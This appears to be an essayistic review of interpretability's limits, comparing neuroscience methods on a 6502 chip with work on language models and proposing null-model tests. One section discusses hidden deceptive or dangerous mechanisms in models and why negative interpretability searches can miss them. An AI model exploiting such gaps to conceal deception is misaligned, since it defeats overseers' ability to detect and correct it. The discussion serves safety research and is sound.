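Size cannot be the only obstacle to explaining a system, because the minimal cell's list of genes is short and nearly a third of them were unexplained at first. The list did not record what each gene does.

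Researchers who study a language model can record and alter every part of it, so missing variables should not limit them. Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs leave things out, but the researchers' own methods create those gaps, and anyone with the model can measure what is missing. The main exception is the model's training history, which is not stored in the finished weights. Cammarata used training history to make sense of a puzzling neuron.

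The other two problems apply fully, because feature dictionaries are unstable and a neuron-level explanation can involve a quarter of a million neurons per token. The practical question is whether complete access to a system is enough to overcome these problems.

### A microprocessor with a known answer

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope. Using software and manual labelling, that team had identified 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and the connections between them. The resulting map was good enough to simulate the voltage on every wire.

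This meant that missing data could not explain the failure. The right answer was also short enough to grasp, since engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, the chip sends the contents of two small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

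Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would point towards this description. They simulated ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated the games as three behaviours, and counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

| Method | What it returned | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store information and ones that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
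| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences in a few transistors | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Correlate transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across many, as in brains | The pattern does not show what they compute |
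| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | These are real signals but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

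The results from disabling transistors are the easiest to misread. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and the test recorded only whether the game drew its first picture. Another game would probably have depended on a different set of transistors. A researcher who did not know the chip might still conclude that the transistors Donkey Kong could not start without were specific to that game. Interpretability researchers could similarly conclude that a feature is specific to one behaviour because disabling it stops that behaviour on the few prompts they try.

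The chip is organised in layers, with transistors forming gates and gates forming adders. None of the methods could recover this organisation, because they examined only single transistors, pairs, regional averages or sums of simple patterns. Each game also uses many operations at once, so a broken game doesn't show which operation failed. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was running. A theory that predicted adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. They also suggested using methods designed to detect hierarchy or compare several processors.

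The roundworm's touch circuit fits this diagnosis. Chalfie and his colleagues studied one simple reflex and had a hypothesis about which cells produced it, so killing those cells was informative.

### Was the test fair?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip's program is separate from its hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's hardware. A brain also has spare circuits that can take over when others fail. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, he proposed the reverse experiment, trying a chip engineer's tool on a brain. A logic analyser, which engineers use to reverse-engineer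 chips, would be useless on a brain, but nobody would conclude that it was a bad instrument.

Jonas and Kording accepted that people should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but replied that brains also have rhythms, modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and a few connections that matter more than most. They saw little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful when applied to a brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, partly agreed, telling Science News that it was unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

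The charge that the methods were naive is partly right, and the paper describes their use as naive. Jonas and Kording used classic techniques and chose complicated games when simpler programs might have isolated one operation. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a good experimenter could work out the chip. But it does show that standard analyses can return orderly, brain-like results that reveal almost nothing about how a machine works, and Sejnowski's objections do not refute that finding.

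Researchers can read a language model exactly and rerun it at will, as they can with the chip, but it resembles the brain in that training formed it and its parts can compensate for one another. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends trained networks as a test for neuroscience's methods because nobody knows the answer in advance. Finding a mechanism that nobody expected would be more impressive than recovering an adder. But researchers could not check their result against a textbook, so they would first have to decide what counts as understanding.

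### Disagreements about what biology shows

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) draw on biology to explain why they believe people can fully interpret neural networks, with an effort comparable to the one biology required. Cells, genes and brains must once have seemed irreducibly complex, yet people developed whole sciences of them and can now intervene in them. Evolution did not select for organisms that people could understand, but limits on energy and space produced recurring designs that people can recognise. Neural networks also have limits, such as their number of parameters, and are much easier to experiment on.

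The word "fully" is the weak point, because biologists learned to control many things without explaining any organism completely. The history supports the claim that sustained work yields useful mechanisms, which is a good reason to fund such work, but includes no example of the finished explanation that Gurnee and colleagues expect. Their own study covered seven models from one family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that much of the analysis was tailored to individual features and took substantial effort.

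Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to fixing software by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

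Gao thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. His team's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work, as he partly concedes, because his team trained its models to be easy to interpret. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that the field has room to improve, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

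The best answer to Gao is the first comment under his essay, which argues that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to a particular question, as Gao could suggest in reply, would not make the answer certain, because the person would still have to check the rest of the model for hidden structure that overturns it. The commenter once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough. That hope became harder to sustain after research found that models can repair themselves when a part is removed, and that some parts work against the answer that others support. The commenter still wants the research to continue, so the dispute is over whether complete understanding is a realistic goal.

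Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend much less on mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. They argue that if someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short account would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

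Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results. Google DeepMind's researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were also worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns spread across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering.

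Their argument from size would also rule out short explanations that already exist. Students can learn a short explanation of the 6502, but this does not mean that engineers could have built the chip from a handful of transistors. A summary can describe how a machine is organised without containing everything needed to rebuild it. Short accounts of learned or evolved systems also exist. *Model reduction as interpretability* describes a model of a cortical neuron with thousands of parameters, whose responses could be predicted with 97 per cent accuracy from three features: where the inputs arrive, over what period the cell adds them up, and how active it has recently been.

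That result held only under specified conditions, so it does not resolve the concern about unusual cases. The same concern applies to top-down methods, because a pattern associated with honesty is also a summary. Whichever level they study, someone certifying that a model will never deceive its users cannot accept exceptions the way a weather forecaster can accept being wrong about one street.

Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Lichtman, a Harvard biologist, argue that evolution left behind so many improvised fixes that a simple explanation of a brain may be hard to find. They propose instead to count a circuit as understood if researchers can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence cells or cut connections, and generate realistic artificial wiring. Their proposal is part of a wider shift described in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, in which neuroscience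 is becoming more concerned with prediction just as machine learning, long concerned with prediction, has begun to look for explanations.

Meeting these standards would be a huge achievement for a brain, but the first two are almost trivial for a language model, because an exact copy of the model meets them. Jonas and Kording likewise had a near-perfect simulation of their chip, and their analyses still did not reveal its organisation. Jain and Lichtman's definition is therefore reasonable for a science that lacks a working copy of what it studies, but less useful for interpretability researchers, who already have one.

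Marblestone is less interested in explaining every part. He and Payne want to compare the circuits that generate reward in five mammal brains, because these circuits send several signals, sometimes competing ones, that steer an animal towards bonding, parenting and play. They hope AI developers could use the circuits as a reference design for an AI system's motives. For that purpose, the reward system's general plan matters much more than the strength of any one synapse. The subtitle of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* credits the brain's success to its reward functions, "not its architecture".

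Unlike an attempt to certify a model, a design hint can be useful even if the map is incomplete. But wiring may be an especially poor guide to reward, which depends heavily on neuromodulators. Marblestone and Payne plan to label the major neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help. Researchers would still have to work out what each circuit rewards and show that a similar arrangement makes an artificial system behave well.

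### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A partial map can reveal a danger. If researchers find a circuit that makes a model lie, and the lying stops when they disable it, gaps elsewhere in the map do not invalidate the finding. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the danger may be in a missing part of the map, like the *CDKL5* exons missing from the gene catalogue.

How reassuring a negative result should be depends on how often the search would find a danger that exists. Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden dangerous mechanism is *p*, the search would detect it with probability *d*, and there are no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of danger is:

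*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 10 per cent and *d* at 80 per cent, a clean result lowers the risk to about 2 per cent. If *d* is only 20 per cent, the risk stays above 8 per cent, so the researchers have learned very little from the search.

The share of a model's activity that a map explains is a poor estimate of *d*. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, so a mechanism that operates only in rare situations may be among the most likely to be missing. Tests with planted flaws, like the one Amodei describes, estimate *d* more directly, but only for flaws like the planted ones.

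Enumerative safety would also have to cover dangers nobody had thought to look for. Listing neurons instead of features would leave no part out, but a neuron could have a rare second use that nobody noticed, or several harmless-looking neurons could do something dangerous together.

The narrower proposal by Elhage and colleagues, to show that certain circuits involve no deception feature, has a similar difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit may include only some of the computation behind a behaviour. It is also hard to establish that the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour, or that it is the only one that fits the evidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review of the field, lists as open problems how to evaluate such claims in a principled way and the limits of what people can comprehend.

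Researchers may still be able to rule some things out. If no chain of non-zero weights leads from one part of a network to another, the first part cannot affect the second. Proving this doesn't require interpreting any features. Such a proof would rarely be possible in an ordinary model, because nearly every part connects to nearly every later part. It might be possible more often in weight-sparse models like Gao's, but it would rule out only one route of influence, not deception in general.

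### Null models and failure criteria

Researchers also need a way to tell whether a structure they have found is meaningful. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous 2026 workshop submission, recommends borrowing null models from network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of nodes and connections. A null model is a randomised version of a network that keeps some of its basic properties. If the randomised versions show the same pattern as the real network, the pattern needs no special explanation.

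Some neuroscientists look for a "rich club", a core of well-connected nodes that also connect heavily to one another. Applied to a language model, the nodes could be attention heads. Suppose the 20 best-connected heads have 114 of the 190 possible connections among themselves. This sounds like a tight core, but heads with many connections will often share some by chance. The researcher therefore shuffles the connections many times, keeping each head's total the same, and divides the real density by the average shuffled one:

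Φ_norm = Φ_real / Φ_random

If the shuffled networks average 110 connections among those heads, the ratio is 1.04 and there is hardly any core to explain. If they average 38, the ratio is 3. The shuffling also has to preserve the order of the layers. Otherwise, later layers would feed earlier ones in some shuffled networks, and the real model could look special merely because its connections all run forward.

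One model can yield many different graphs, so the submission proposes a "graph contract" in which researchers state what the nodes are, how they measure a connection, which prompts they use, which null model they compare against and what behaviour the graph should predict. A connection could be a weight, a correlation between two activations, or the effect that changing one part has on another, and these measures need not agree.

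The submission sets out eight claims and what would refute each. The rich-club claim fails if the ratio is 1 or less, or if the overlap between the core heads and the heads that separate tests identify as important is no greater than chance. A claim that heads form functional groups fails if the groups do not match independently labelled functions, such as copying text or refusing requests. In the proposed first experiment, researchers would measure connections by altering one head's activity and observing the effect on others. They would then check whether the resulting graph predicts the effects of changes not used to build it. The claim fails if the graph predicts these effects no better than a simple count of components.

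The choice of comparison text can matter as much as the test. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of research-paper titles. But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest was section headings. The score was high because the comparison text was mostly random text, which contains few headings.

The submission reports no experiments on language models and does not claim that findings about brains will carry over to them. It warns that researchers can change the result through their choice of prompts, thresholds or null model, so they should report how much it depends on each. A result can also pass the test without explaining anything. Jonas and Kording compared their chip with a shuffled version and found that its transistors were far more coordinated than chance would allow, but this did not lead them to the adder.
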